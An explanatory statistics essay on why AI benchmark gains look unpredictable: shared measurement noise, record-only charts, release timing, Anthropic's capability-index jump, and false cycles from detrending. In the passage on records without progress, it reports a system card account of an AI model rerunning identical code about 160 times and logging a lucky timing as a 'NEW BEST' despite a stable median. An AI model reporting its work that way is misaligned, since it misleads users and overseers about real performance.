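### The post and its comparisons

In May 2022 Alyssa Vance published *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* Researchers already knew that pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, and Vance asked whether performance on individual tasks improves as regularly. If some tasks are easy for AI to learn and others are hard, the tasks where performance rises most between a small model and a medium one should also be those where it rises most between the medium model and a large one.

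Vance took scores from the papers on three language models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Most of the tasks came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by the research community. For each task Vance calculated two successive gains, then checked whether the two were correlated across tasks.

On both BIG-bench and MMLU, the gain from a small version of Gopher to one with 7 billion parameters was uncorrelated with the gain from there to the full 280 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Gains up to Gopher did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variance in the gain from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). Results were similar on a set of 30 standard language-understanding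 tasks.

Vance considered two explanations: lasting differences in difficulty between tasks, which would make the correlation positive, and random error in each model's scores, which would make it negative. The two effects could cancel, but Vance thought they were unlikely to do so exactly in every comparison. Vance suggested that task performance may resemble a stock index, which rises over time in unpredictable steps.

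A reader called Tamay noticed one exception, that gains among the smallest Gopher models were negatively correlated. Vance added this to the post and suggested that such small models might differ only by noise.

### One middle score in two gains

For a given task, let G₁ and G₂ be the true gains, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in the scores of the small, medium and large models. The measured gains are

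g₁ = G₁ + e₂ − e₁

g₂ = G₂ + e₃ − e₂

The medium model's error raises one gain and lowers the other. Suppose that across tasks the true gains have variance v and covariance c, and that the errors are independent with variance s². Then

Cov(g₁, g₂) = c − s²

Var(g₁) = Var(g₂) = v + 2s²

Corr(g₁, g₂) = (c − s²) / (v + 2s²)

If every task has the same true gain, v and c are zero and the correlation is −1/2, as in a single series. If true gains differ between tasks and the differences persist, c is positive and offsets the negative contribution of s². The measured correlation is zero when c equals s².

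Errors large enough to matter are common. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, sets a minimum of 100 test questions per subject. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points, so the table uses s² = 25.

| Standard deviation of true gains | Measured correlation if gains do not persist | True correlation that measures as zero |
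|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| 7 points | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| 10 points | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| 20 points | −0.06 | 0.06 |

In the second row, noise reduces a true correlation of 0.5 to zero. The PaLM result could also greatly understate persistence. Its R² of 0.04 means a correlation of either 0.2 or −0.2. If the correlation is positive and the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same amount of noise implies a true correlation of 0.55.

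The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, because with 60 tasks an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so values between −0.25 and 0.25 are hard to tell from zero. Several of the comparisons in the post also used the same Gopher models, so they were not independent trials.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who argued that percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. Gwern also argued that a model's score on a task would change if the task's authors wrote new questions, or if the developers retrained the model with a different random seed, and that so much error would push any correlation towards zero. Gwern further objected to treating 62 tasks as 62 observations when they all came from one pair of models.

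Vance reran the Gopher comparisons in logits, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale at both ends. The correlation was still zero, even after an adjustment for guessing on MMLU. Few scores were above 90%, so a ceiling did not explain the result. Vance also simulated 60 tasks with different ratios of real variation to noise. Heavy noise made the correlation negative, and values of almost exactly zero were unusual. Vance therefore concluded that noise could not explain the results.

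Vance was right about the direction of the effect. Independent errors in two measurements move their correlation towards zero, as Gwern said, but these two gains share an error, which pulls their correlation below zero. It is harder to say how far below zero it should be.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, reports MMLU scores for models of different sizes. Across 45 of the subjects, the gain from 400 million to about 1 billion parameters has a correlation of −0.58 with the gain from there to 7 billion. This is close to the −0.5 expected from noise alone, and all three models score near 25%, the expected result of guessing among four options. The correlation between the gain from 400 million to 7 billion and the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion is −0.03.

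Noise has much less influence on this second figure. The gains up to 7 billion parameters have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, but those from 7 to 280 billion have one of 15.9, because the largest model learned some subjects far better than others. When the spreads differ, the denominator of the formula is the product of the two standard deviations, here about 94. The medium model averages 29%, at which s² is about 21 for a subject with 100 questions and 8 for one with 250. With no persistence, the expected correlation is therefore between −0.22 and −0.09. The standard error for 45 subjects is 0.15, so a result of −0.03 is consistent with both noise alone and moderate persistence. A later reply to Vance also argued, without the arithmetic, that the jump to 280 billion parameters was too large for the reversal to dominate clearly.

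The logit rerun does not solve the problem at the bottom of the scale, where the small models' scores are weak evidence of their ability in any one subject. Vance cited a test showing that the 7-billion-parameter model was better than the 400-million-parameter one, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷. That test concerns the average score, which rose by about four points, but predicting the next step requires knowing which subjects gained more than others. The variance of the gains across subjects is 35. Independent sampling errors would account for 16 of that if each subject had 250 questions, and for all of it if each had 100.

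Gwern's objection about the single pair of models also holds. Vance correctly replied that tasks are not arbitrary groups of questions, because questions within a task resemble each other, but the comparison still covers only one pair of models. If Gopher's training data happened to be rich in history, for example, several history subjects would gain together, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the standard error of 0.15.

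Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the zero correlation, arguing that pure noise would make it negative, so there must be just enough signal to offset the noise (the case where c equals s²). This reasoning works when noise is large compared with the real differences between gains. It is weak for the step to 280 billion parameters, where the correlation should be only slightly below zero even if gains did not persist at all.

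Several commenters proposed an explanation that depends little on noise. Performance on a task may stay flat until models reach a certain size, then rise quickly and level off, with the rise starting at a different size for each task. High-school US history looks like this in the Gopher data, where the four models scored 26%, 25%, 28% and 79%. In high-school mathematics they scored 27%, 25%, 23% and 24%, so any rise had not yet begun.

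One commenter listed the ten ways in which three models can fall on such a curve. Four give a positive correlation, four give none and two give a slightly negative one. The correlation is positive only if the medium model is on the rising part. If the rise is usually over within a forty-fold increase in size, such as from 7 to 280 billion parameters, the medium model will be on the rising part for few tasks. The true covariance c would then be close to zero even though every task followed a smooth curve. Results from three widely spaced models are not enough to tell this apart from persistence masked by noise.

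### Measuring the gains on different questions

An analyst who has the results for individual questions can remove much of the shared error by splitting each task's questions at random into two halves, then measuring the first gain on one half and the second gain on the other. The medium model then has two separate scores, so good luck on one half no longer affects both gains.

The covariance between the gains becomes c instead of c − s². Each half has only half as many questions, so the variance of each score's error doubles to 2s² and the correlation is

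c / (v + 4s²)

With v = 100 and c = s² = 25, the true correlation is 0.25, but the full set of questions gives zero and the split gives 0.125. To recover the true value, the analyst also measures the same gain on both halves. The sampling errors of those two measurements are independent, so their covariance estimates v. The true correlation is c/v. Averaging the results over many random splits makes the answer depend less on any one split.

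This removes the bias but does not add information. With 57 tasks, the 0.125 would have a standard error of about 0.13, and correcting it to 0.25 would double that error too. The published tables used in the 2022 dispute contained only task averages, so nobody could have applied the method to them.

Splitting the questions also does not remove errors that affect a whole task. A model may do badly with a particular prompt format, or its training data may contain the answers to a test. A lucky random seed may also make a model better at chemistry than its successor. That ability is real, but it does not carry over to the next model, so it reverses in the same way as measurement error. If such effects have variance w², the covariance from the split is c − w². Estimating w² requires repeated training runs or many different models.

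### Predictions from longer series of models

A year after the post, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, then fitted an S-curve relating benchmark scores to loss. It tested the predictions by extrapolating from the less capable models' scores to those of the more capable ones.

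The average error for whole benchmarks was six percentage points when the extrapolation covered a tenfold increase in compute. Single tasks were harder to predict, but the fitted curves still beat both chance and a simple forecast based on each task's average. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. Predictions were poor when all the models available for the fit were weak, as they were on MMLU before the largest Gopher model.

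Epoch AI attributed the earlier finding of unpredictability to the small number of models. Its back-tests show that task scores are far from random, but they test forecasts of a score's level, which is easier to predict than which tasks will gain most. A task that is easy for one model is usually easy for the next, so even a forecast of no change is very informative about levels, though it can't identify which tasks will gain most.

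The difference between predicting scores and predicting gains matters just as much for a more optimistic result, because small gains can be unpredictable even when scores are highly predictable. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench results from six families of models. It explained over 95% of the variance in randomly chosen scores left out of the training data. The figure fell to 86% in a harder test that held out every result pairing certain families with certain tasks, though the network still saw those families on other tasks and those tasks with other families. The typical error in the easier test was just under five points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in predicting a gain would be about seven points, which is more than the spread of the gains between Gopher's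 two smaller models.

Multiple-choice tasks have a further problem, because a model chooses the right option only if it gives every wrong one a lower probability, and the probabilities of particular wrong answers fluctuate as models grow. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compared training compute with the log of the probability that models gave to the correct answer on each question of ARC-Challenge, a science test. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. It was that high for only 40% when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, and for fewer still when they marked each answer right or wrong.

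### How much noise comes from training

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured some of the error that splitting the questions cannot remove. They used 465 models and 30 benchmarks. To study the effects of chance, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten differing only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the training data.

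Their standard measure of noise, which takes less computation, is the standard deviation of a model's scores over the last few checkpoints (copies saved during training) divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, this predicted the noise from different starting values with an R² of 0.82 and from different data orders with an R² of 0.86. Benchmarks that are noisy by one measure therefore tend to be noisy by the others, but the amounts of noise may differ, so checkpoints alone do not give the w² needed above.

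The last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model scored within 1.7 percentage points of one another on ARC-Challenge. If the scores vary independently and normally, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points, far below the five-point sampling error of a 100-question task. However, checkpoints from one run share most of their training, while successive models from a laboratory may differ in data, design and size.

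Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the largest difference in score between any two models of similar training compute, divided by their average score. They then measured how often the dataset that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two large ones. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone predicted this rate well, but their ratio accounted for 63% of the variance. The 2022 formula similarly depends on the size of the real variation between gains relative to the noise.

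Adding questions did not always help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios ranked models more reliably than all 57 together. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but this is weak evidence because chance alone would put about seven there.

Scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong, had a larger effect. On MBPP, a programming test, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Rankings of small models predicted rankings of large ones better on 90% of the benchmarks, and forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results improved on 73%. On SQuAD, a reading test, the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% even though the signal-to-noise ratio improved.

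Small models can also do badly because developers chose poor training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different numbers of settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not see the regular fall in loss as models grew. With 64 they could see it, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately enough to predict the loss of larger models. Good settings were rarer for the smallest models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random choices came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned model distorts both the gain from the previous model and the gain to the next one, as measurement error does.

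## Yearly changes, uneven release dates and record-only charts

Gains from one release to the next vary so much that analysts usually prepare the data another way before looking for a change of pace. They compare each score with the score a year earlier, divide gains by the time between releases, or keep only the models that set a record. Each method moves the noise somewhere else in the chart. To see where, suppose the ten models in the example came out a quarter apart, so the trend is 16 points a year.

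### Changes over a year

Take a series without lasting shocks and subtract from each score the one k releases earlier:

Dₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋ₖ = kb + eₜ − eₜ₋ₖ

The noise in a yearly change has variance 2s², the same as in an ordinary gain, but the trend contributes k times as much. In the example, the typical error is still 3.2 points, but the normal change is 16 points instead of 4. With noise of this size, scores almost never fall over a full year.

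But each error still appears twice with opposite signs, k releases apart. The autocorrelation of −1/2 therefore moves from lag 1 to lag k and is zero at all other lags.

| Release | Score | Score a year earlier | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 98 | 22 |
| 6 | 120 | 105 | 15 |
| 7 | 126 | 106 | 20 |
| 8 | 125 | 115 | 10 |
| 9 | 131 | 120 | 11 |
| 10 | 134 | 120 | 14 |

One lucky score accounts for eight points of the apparent 11-point drop in growth between the fifth release and the ninth. The fifth model scored four points too high by chance, which raised measured growth at the fifth release from 18 points to 22 and lowered it at the ninth from 15 to 11.

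Economists call this a base effect. If petrol prices jump one month, annual inflation drops twelve months later, even if nothing unusual happens to prices that month. The yearly figure changes by the newest gain minus the gain that drops out of the window. At the eighth release it fell by ten points because a gain of −1 replaced a gain of 9. A normal gain is four, so half of that fall came from the unusually large gain a year earlier.

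Lasting shocks have a different effect. A yearly change then contains the last k shocks, and two yearly changes that are j releases apart have k − j of them in common, so for j below k

ρ(j) = (k − j) / k

With four releases a year, the autocorrelations of the yearly changes are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three releases, and zero after that, so independent shocks turn into smooth waves. Suppose the ten numbers in the example's noise column were lasting shocks instead. The yearly changes from the fifth release on would be 22, 21, 25, 19, 14 and 12, which looks like a boom followed by a long slump. Capability really would have grown by only 12 points in the last year, but the slope stayed at 16 points a year throughout, which is still the best forecast for the next year.

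When yearly changes contain both real variation in progress and noise, their autocorrelation is (k − j)q/(kq + 2) at each lag j below k and −1/(kq + 2) at lag k. With q = 1 and four releases a year, the values are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and −0.17, so the correlation falls steadily and turns slightly negative at a lag of one year. Noise makes up a third of the variance of yearly changes in this example, compared with two thirds for single gains. Its share falls below a fifth when q exceeds 2 for yearly changes, or 8 for single gains.

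These waves can easily distort a statistical test, because the ten releases yield six yearly changes but only two that do not overlap. An analyst who treats all six as independent will find changes of pace that come only from the overlap.

### Dividing by a short gap

Models come out at irregular intervals, so analysts often convert each gain to an annual rate. The noise in that rate has a standard deviation of s√2/Δ, where Δ is the time between the two releases in years. The table uses the noise level and the trend of 16 points a year from the example.

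| Time between releases | Standard deviation of the annual rate | Chance that the rate is negative |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | almost none |
| One quarter | 13 | 11% |
| One month | 39 | 34% |
| Two weeks | 84 | 42% |

Over two weeks, the measured rate is equally likely to be negative or more than double the true pace. It falls between zero and double the true pace only about one time in seven.

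A single short gap between releases can distort the average annual rate. Suppose the laboratory in the example releases an extra model two weeks after the fifth, exactly on the trend, and testers measure it without error. It scores 116.6, which is 3.4 points below the fifth model's lucky score, so the annual rate for those two weeks is −88. The average of all the annual rates falls from 16 to 7, even though the trend is steady, because a simple average gives two weeks as much weight as a quarter. Dividing the total gain by the total time still gives 16, and so does weighting each rate by the length of its gap. Fitting a line against the actual dates also avoids dividing by a short gap.

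Even rounding matters over intervals this short. Epoch AI's results page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a score of 157 for that model on the public Epoch Capabilities Index and 156 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks earlier. Because both scores are rounded to whole numbers, the actual gain could be anywhere from zero to two points, which is equivalent to zero to about ten points a year.

More frequent releases also lower the shock-to-noise ratio, q, because fewer lasting shocks accumulate in a fortnight than in a quarter, while each test is just as noisy. If q is 1 for quarterly releases, it is about 0.15 for fortnightly ones, and the autocorrelation of the gains goes from −0.33 to −0.46.

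### Charts that keep only the records

A record-only chart can never go down, so it doesn't show reversals. In the example, the sixth model ties with the fifth and the eighth scores below the seventh, so the chart omits both and shows eight records: 98, 105, 106, 115, 120, 126, 131 and 134.

The chart now has two plateaus, each half a year long, during which true capability rose by eight points. The first began because the fifth model scored four points too high. Its score equaled the next model's true capability, so the next model had only an even chance of beating it.

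The errors left on a record-only chart are positive on average, because a negative error is a common reason for a model to miss the record. In the example, the errors average +0.4 points for the eight records and −1.5 for the two omitted models. This bias is small when each model is much better than the last, but it grows as releases become more frequent. The next table shows what to expect if the errors are normally distributed with the example's spread and the trend stays at 16 points a year.

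| Releases per year | Share of models that set a record | Average error of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | +0.3 |
| 8 | 68% | +0.9 |
| 26 | 34% | +2.1 |

A constant upward bias in the records does not affect the slope, since it raises the whole line equally, but a change in the bias can look like a change in the rate of progress. If laboratories move from quarterly to fortnightly releases, the records rise by nearly two points relative to the trend, and the chart shows a burst of progress that did not happen. If they return to quarterly releases, the chart shows a matching false slowdown.

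The average gain per record is also hard to interpret. In the example, it is 5.1 points, compared with 4 points per release, because it excludes two models.

### Records without progress

Record-only charts rise even when the models don't improve. If ten equally capable models take a noisy test, the first automatically sets a record, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a new one, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. With the example's noise, the best score ends up about 3.5 points above the models' true level.

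An AI model deliberately repeated a noisy measurement to get a record, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it logged a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST".

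When records come from luck alone, the gaps between them tend to get longer. If the current record is in the top 10% of possible results, beating it takes about ten attempts. The new record will be higher within that top 10%, so beating it takes even more. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) shows that if the rate of attempts is constant, each gap is typically about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

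They looked for this pattern in 1,731 world records from speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) and 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. The gaps in both were roughly constant or grew slowly. That rules out a fixed number of attempts per year at a task where nobody is getting better. It does not quite rule out luck, because a rapidly growing number of attempts would also keep the gaps from lengthening. The number of AI models has grown a great deal.

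The size of the improvements followed a more regular pattern. On machine-learning benchmarks, measured in log-odds so that the ceiling matters less, the typical improvement shrank in proportion to n^−0.57, where n counts the improvements so far. The tenth was about a quarter the size of the first. In speedrunning the exponent was −0.93, and the tenth improvement was about an eighth the size of the first. A chart with one bar per record will therefore usually show shrinking bars. Whether progress per year is slowing also depends on how often records are set.

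Individual improvements varied widely around this pattern. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that 95% of them fall within a range whose upper end is about 54 times its lower end, and that roughly one in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones. A single very large or very small improvement is therefore weak evidence that the pace has changed. Their model has no separate term for measurement error, so some of this variation may come from luck in the scores. They also had little data on trend breaks. Only a few of the 25 speedrunning series appeared to contain a break, and none appeared to contain two. The longest machine-learning series had 14 records.

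### Epoch's four ways of preparing the data

Epoch AI prepared each capability measure in four ways for its study of whether progress had accelerated. One keeps only record scores, each on its model's release date, which had been the usual practice at Epoch and METR. Another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turn the records into daily data, either by carrying the best score forward until a model beats it or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

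If all ten models in the example count as main releases, the four methods give these results.

| Preparation | Slope of a fitted line, points per year | The half-year after the fifth release |
|---|---|---|
| Main releases | 15.4 | no gain, then 6 points |
| Records on release | 15.8 | one gain of 6 points |
| Best score each day | 15.8 | flat, then a jump of 6 points |
| Interpolated each day | 15.8 | steady rise of 6 points |

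The choice of preparation hardly affects the overall slope, but none of the four removes the false slowdown. Every version includes the first, fifth and tenth models, which score 98, 120 and 134, so growth is always 22 points a year up to the fifth release and 11 afterwards. Epoch reports that its broad conclusions held under all four preparations. This is a good check that the conclusions don't depend on how the data were handled, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate datasets, because the four versions share most of their measurement errors.

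Epoch interpolates because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the pace is constant. Between releases, the best available score stays flat while the trend keeps rising. On average, the daily best is about two points below the example's trend with quarterly releases and only 0.3 points below with fortnightly releases. Switching from quarterly to fortnightly releases would therefore raise the daily best by 1.7 points relative to the trend, in addition to the extra upward bias from selection. Together, the two effects would raise it by about 3.3 points, which is two and a half months of progress.

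Interpolation removes the first effect but not the second, because it still joins up records. It also hides a plateau that is still going on, because the line can't be extended until the next record is set. The daily best shows such a plateau, but the plateau looks the same whether progress has really stalled or the last record was unusually lucky.

Using the main releases avoids selecting models by score, and it is the only one of the four methods that can show a fall. But the laboratories decide which models get a new version number, and they may well give the more impressive names to the models that did best.

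Converting to daily data also increases the number of values without adding information. The example's eight records would become more than 800 daily values. When Epoch tested how much its results depended on particular observations, it dropped single releases from the release data. For the daily data, it dropped continuous blocks of 10%, because removing one day would change almost nothing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

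An Anthropic chart from April 2026 had all these problems. Anthropic tracks its own models on a version of the Epoch index that adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. It plots only models that advance its frontier, and only the best-scoring settings for each model. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend line. Anthropic fitted two straight segments, and the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the segments met.

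The higher ratio came from putting the join at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives the two slopes as 15.7 and 67.4 points a year. Over two months, an error of one point in either score changes the annual rate by six points. Anthropic later gave the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8, a range wide enough to change the annual rate by about 40 points.

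The essay explored what would happen if progress continued at about three times the old pace. At that pace, AI models would have an even chance by the end of 2026 of completing tasks that take a person more than five years. The essay did not present this as likely and described the jump as probably an outlier.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above. In order of release, the index rose sharply with Mythos Preview and fell by about 4.5 points nine days later, an annual rate of roughly −180 points.

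A lucky score produces a large gain followed by a near-complete reversal, and errors specific to one test run do occur in this kind of data. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and for a long time the company ran it on whatever type of processor was available. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware in June 2026, the results for individual models changed by up to 59%. Mythos Preview's speed-up was 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6 in the original results, but twice that of Opus 4.6 on equal hardware.

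Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Based on the published interval, an error of 5.8 points would be about 3.4 standard errors, or a little under three after roughly allowing for uncertainty in the line.

The drop after nine days also reflects a switch from a large model to a smaller one. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, attributes Mythos Preview's position to its extra size. The essay on the jump cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7 as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview but better than Opus 4.6.

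Such switches can closely imitate noise. If a laboratory alternates between two sizes of model and both improve at the same steady rate, each gain from a small model to a large one overstates that rate, and each gain from a large model to a small one understates it. The autocorrelation of the gains approaches −1, a stronger negative correlation than noise can produce. Comparing each model with earlier ones of the same size avoids this problem, and on that basis Opus 4.7 was an ordinary step along the Opus line.

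Later models provided better evidence than any analysis of the first two. In June Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at 161.3. That was 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview and about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. A return to the line would have suggested that Mythos Preview's score was luck, while a larger gap would have suggested that the pace had increased for good. The smaller models stayed near the line for a while. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic had scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3.

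Then in July Anthropic reported a score of 162.1 for Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old trend. Model size alone can't explain that score. By September Anthropic had concluded that the jump was a one-time event that raised the whole trend line. In the terms used here, it was a lasting shock, and it seems to have reached the largest models first.

The same system cards contain a false stall for anyone who copies the headline score from each.

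| Model | Score in its own system card | Score in the September refit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | 162.0 |

In the September refit, which puts all three models on one scale, each model scored about 1.3 points higher than the one before. In the headline scores, progress instead slowed and then stopped. Anthropic notes that the shifts between refits are well within the error bars, but the shifts are as large as the gains.

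The slope since the jump is still very uncertain. Mythos 5.1 came about three months after Mythos 5 and scored 2.5 points higher, a rate of roughly 10 points a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 14 points a year for that rate, which is too large to tell whether progress has continued at the old pace or at twice that pace.

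## False cycles from subtracting a fitted trend

Subtracting a fitted line from a series whose shocks last is the opposite mistake to overdifferencing. If the series is a random walk, its distances from the line (the residuals) swing slowly above and below zero, so a chart of them looks like a boom followed by a reversal.

### Why the residuals have to swing

A least-squares line minimises the sum of the squared residuals. Setting the derivatives with respect to the line's height and slope to zero gives two conditions on the residuals rₜ:

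Σrₜ = 0 and Σt·rₜ = 0

The first condition prevents the residuals from all lying on one side of the line. The two conditions together also rule out a single crossing. Suppose the residuals were negative up to some date c and positive afterwards. Every product (t − c)rₜ would then be positive, or zero at c itself, so their sum would be positive. But that sum equals Σt·rₜ − cΣrₜ, which is zero. The residuals must therefore change sign at least twice, so any series has at least three phases around its fitted line: above, below and above again, or the reverse.

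Independent noise crosses the line so often that nobody notices this minimum. A random walk drifts away from the line and comes back slowly, so a short record may contain only the three phases. The table uses the noise column of the ten-release example as lasting shocks, added to the usual four points per release.

| Release | Lasting shock | Score | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
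| 1 | −2 | 98 | 98.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | +1 | 103 | 103.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 105 | 108.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | +3 | 112 | 112.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +4 | 120 | 117.0 | +3.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 124 | 121.6 | +2.4 |
| 7 | +2 | 130 | 126.1 | +3.9 |
| 8 | −3 | 131 | 130.6 | +0.4 |
| 9 | −1 | 134 | 135.1 | −1.1 |
| 10 | −2 | 136 | 139.7 | −3.7 |

The residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of +0.43. When the same ten numbers are measurement noise, the figure is −0.03.

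The last three releases added only six points instead of the usual twelve, but the scores have no tendency to return to the fitted trend line. An analyst who expects them to return will forecast 144 for the next model, while the best forecast is 140.

### How long the false cycle lasts

In *A Note on Trend Removal Methods*, Ord, Hayya and Chan (1977) worked out what each method of removing a trend does to the wrong kind of series. Differencing a straight trend with noise produces the autocorrelation of −0.50 derived earlier and exaggerates fast fluctuations. Subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves large positive autocorrelations at the first few lags and exaggerates slow fluctuations.

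They also calculated the expected autocovariances of the residuals, averaged over the sample. These depend on the length of the sample, whereas a real property of the series would not. In a working paper that builds on this result, Nelson and Kang (1979) describe the expected autocovariance as falling almost in a straight line as the lag grows, and more slowly in longer samples.

The published version, *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981), reports that the residuals vary most strongly at a period of 0.83 times the sample length. Ten releases would give a false cycle of about eight releases, and forty would give one of about 33. In the table, the residuals rise from their early low at the third release to their peak at the seventh, which is half of an eight-release cycle. Nelson and Kang's simulations also suggest that autocorrelation in the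 gains makes little difference, so moderate measurement noise should not remove the cycle.

The cycle grows with the sample because any stretch of a random walk, suitably rescaled, has the same statistical properties as any other stretch (Pollock 2014, *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*). Pollock calculates that the peak is at 1.265 cycles per sample, so each cycle lasts about 0.79 of the sample length. If an apparent cycle in AI progress gets longer when the analyst adds older models to the chart, it probably comes from the fitted line.

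The fitted line can also show a trend that doesn't exist. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted lines to random walks with no drift. Time appeared to explain about 44% of the variance, regardless of sample length, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. The average squared distance from the fitted line was only about 14% of the average squared distance from the starting point. This is close to the theoretical result for a long walk of n steps, where the two averages are n/15 and n/2 times the variance of a single step, giving a ratio of 2/15, or about 13%.

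Pairs of unrelated random walks also appeared correlated after detrending. Scores on two benchmarks that seem to rise and fall together around their own trend lines therefore provide only weak evidence of a common cause.

Some diagnostics give better warning than others. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, derived how the usual statistics behave in large samples when an analyst wrongly includes a time trend. Standard F tests and Hausman tests did not separate the two kinds of series adequately. The Durbin–Watson statistic was much more useful:

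DW = Σ(rₜ − rₜ₋₁)² / Σrₜ²

It is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they barely change from one date to the next. In the example it is 1.9 if the ten numbers are noise and 0.9 if they are lasting shocks.

### Waves from averaging

Averaging can also create a false cycle. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky took random numbers from a public lottery, applied a moving average and obtained a series that looked like a business cycle. The same year, Udny Yule showed that random shocks can produce very regular cycles when each value also depends on the two before it. Economists call this the Slutsky–Yule effect. Pollock recounts a well-known example, in which Howrey (1968) found that the long swings Simon Kuznets had reported in economic growth were artefacts of how Kuznets had processed the data.

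The ten noise values of the original example show how little averaging it takes. Their successive three-release averages are

−1.0, +0.7, +1.7, +2.3, +2.0, −0.3, −0.7, −2.0

Averaging has turned the zigzag into a single smooth wave. Neighbouring averages share two of their three errors, so their correlation is 2/3. Growth in the smoothed scores appears to slow from 5.7 points per release at the start to 2.7 at the end, although the true trend is a straight line.

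### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

Economists often want a trend that can bend. The Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter, their most popular tool for this, chooses the trend values gₜ that minimise

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λΣ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. When λ is zero, the trend follows the data. As λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott suggested λ = 1,600 for quarterly data because they considered both a 5% deviation from trend and a change of one eighth of a percentage point in quarterly growth moderately large. The ratio of 5 to 1/8 is 40, and the square of 40 is 1,600.

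Cogley and Nason (1995) worked out what this filter does to a random walk. Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, restates the result: although the steps of the walk are unpredictable, the filtered series is highly predictable, with patterns that depend only on λ. The length of the dominant cycle follows from the formula. For slow cycles of frequency ω (in radians per period), the filter leaves a fraction λω⁴/(1 + λω⁴) of their height in the residuals, and the variance of a random walk is roughly proportional to 1/ω². Squaring the fraction and multiplying it by 1/ω² gives a curve that peaks at λω⁴ = 3, so the dominant period is

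2π(λ/3)^(1/4)

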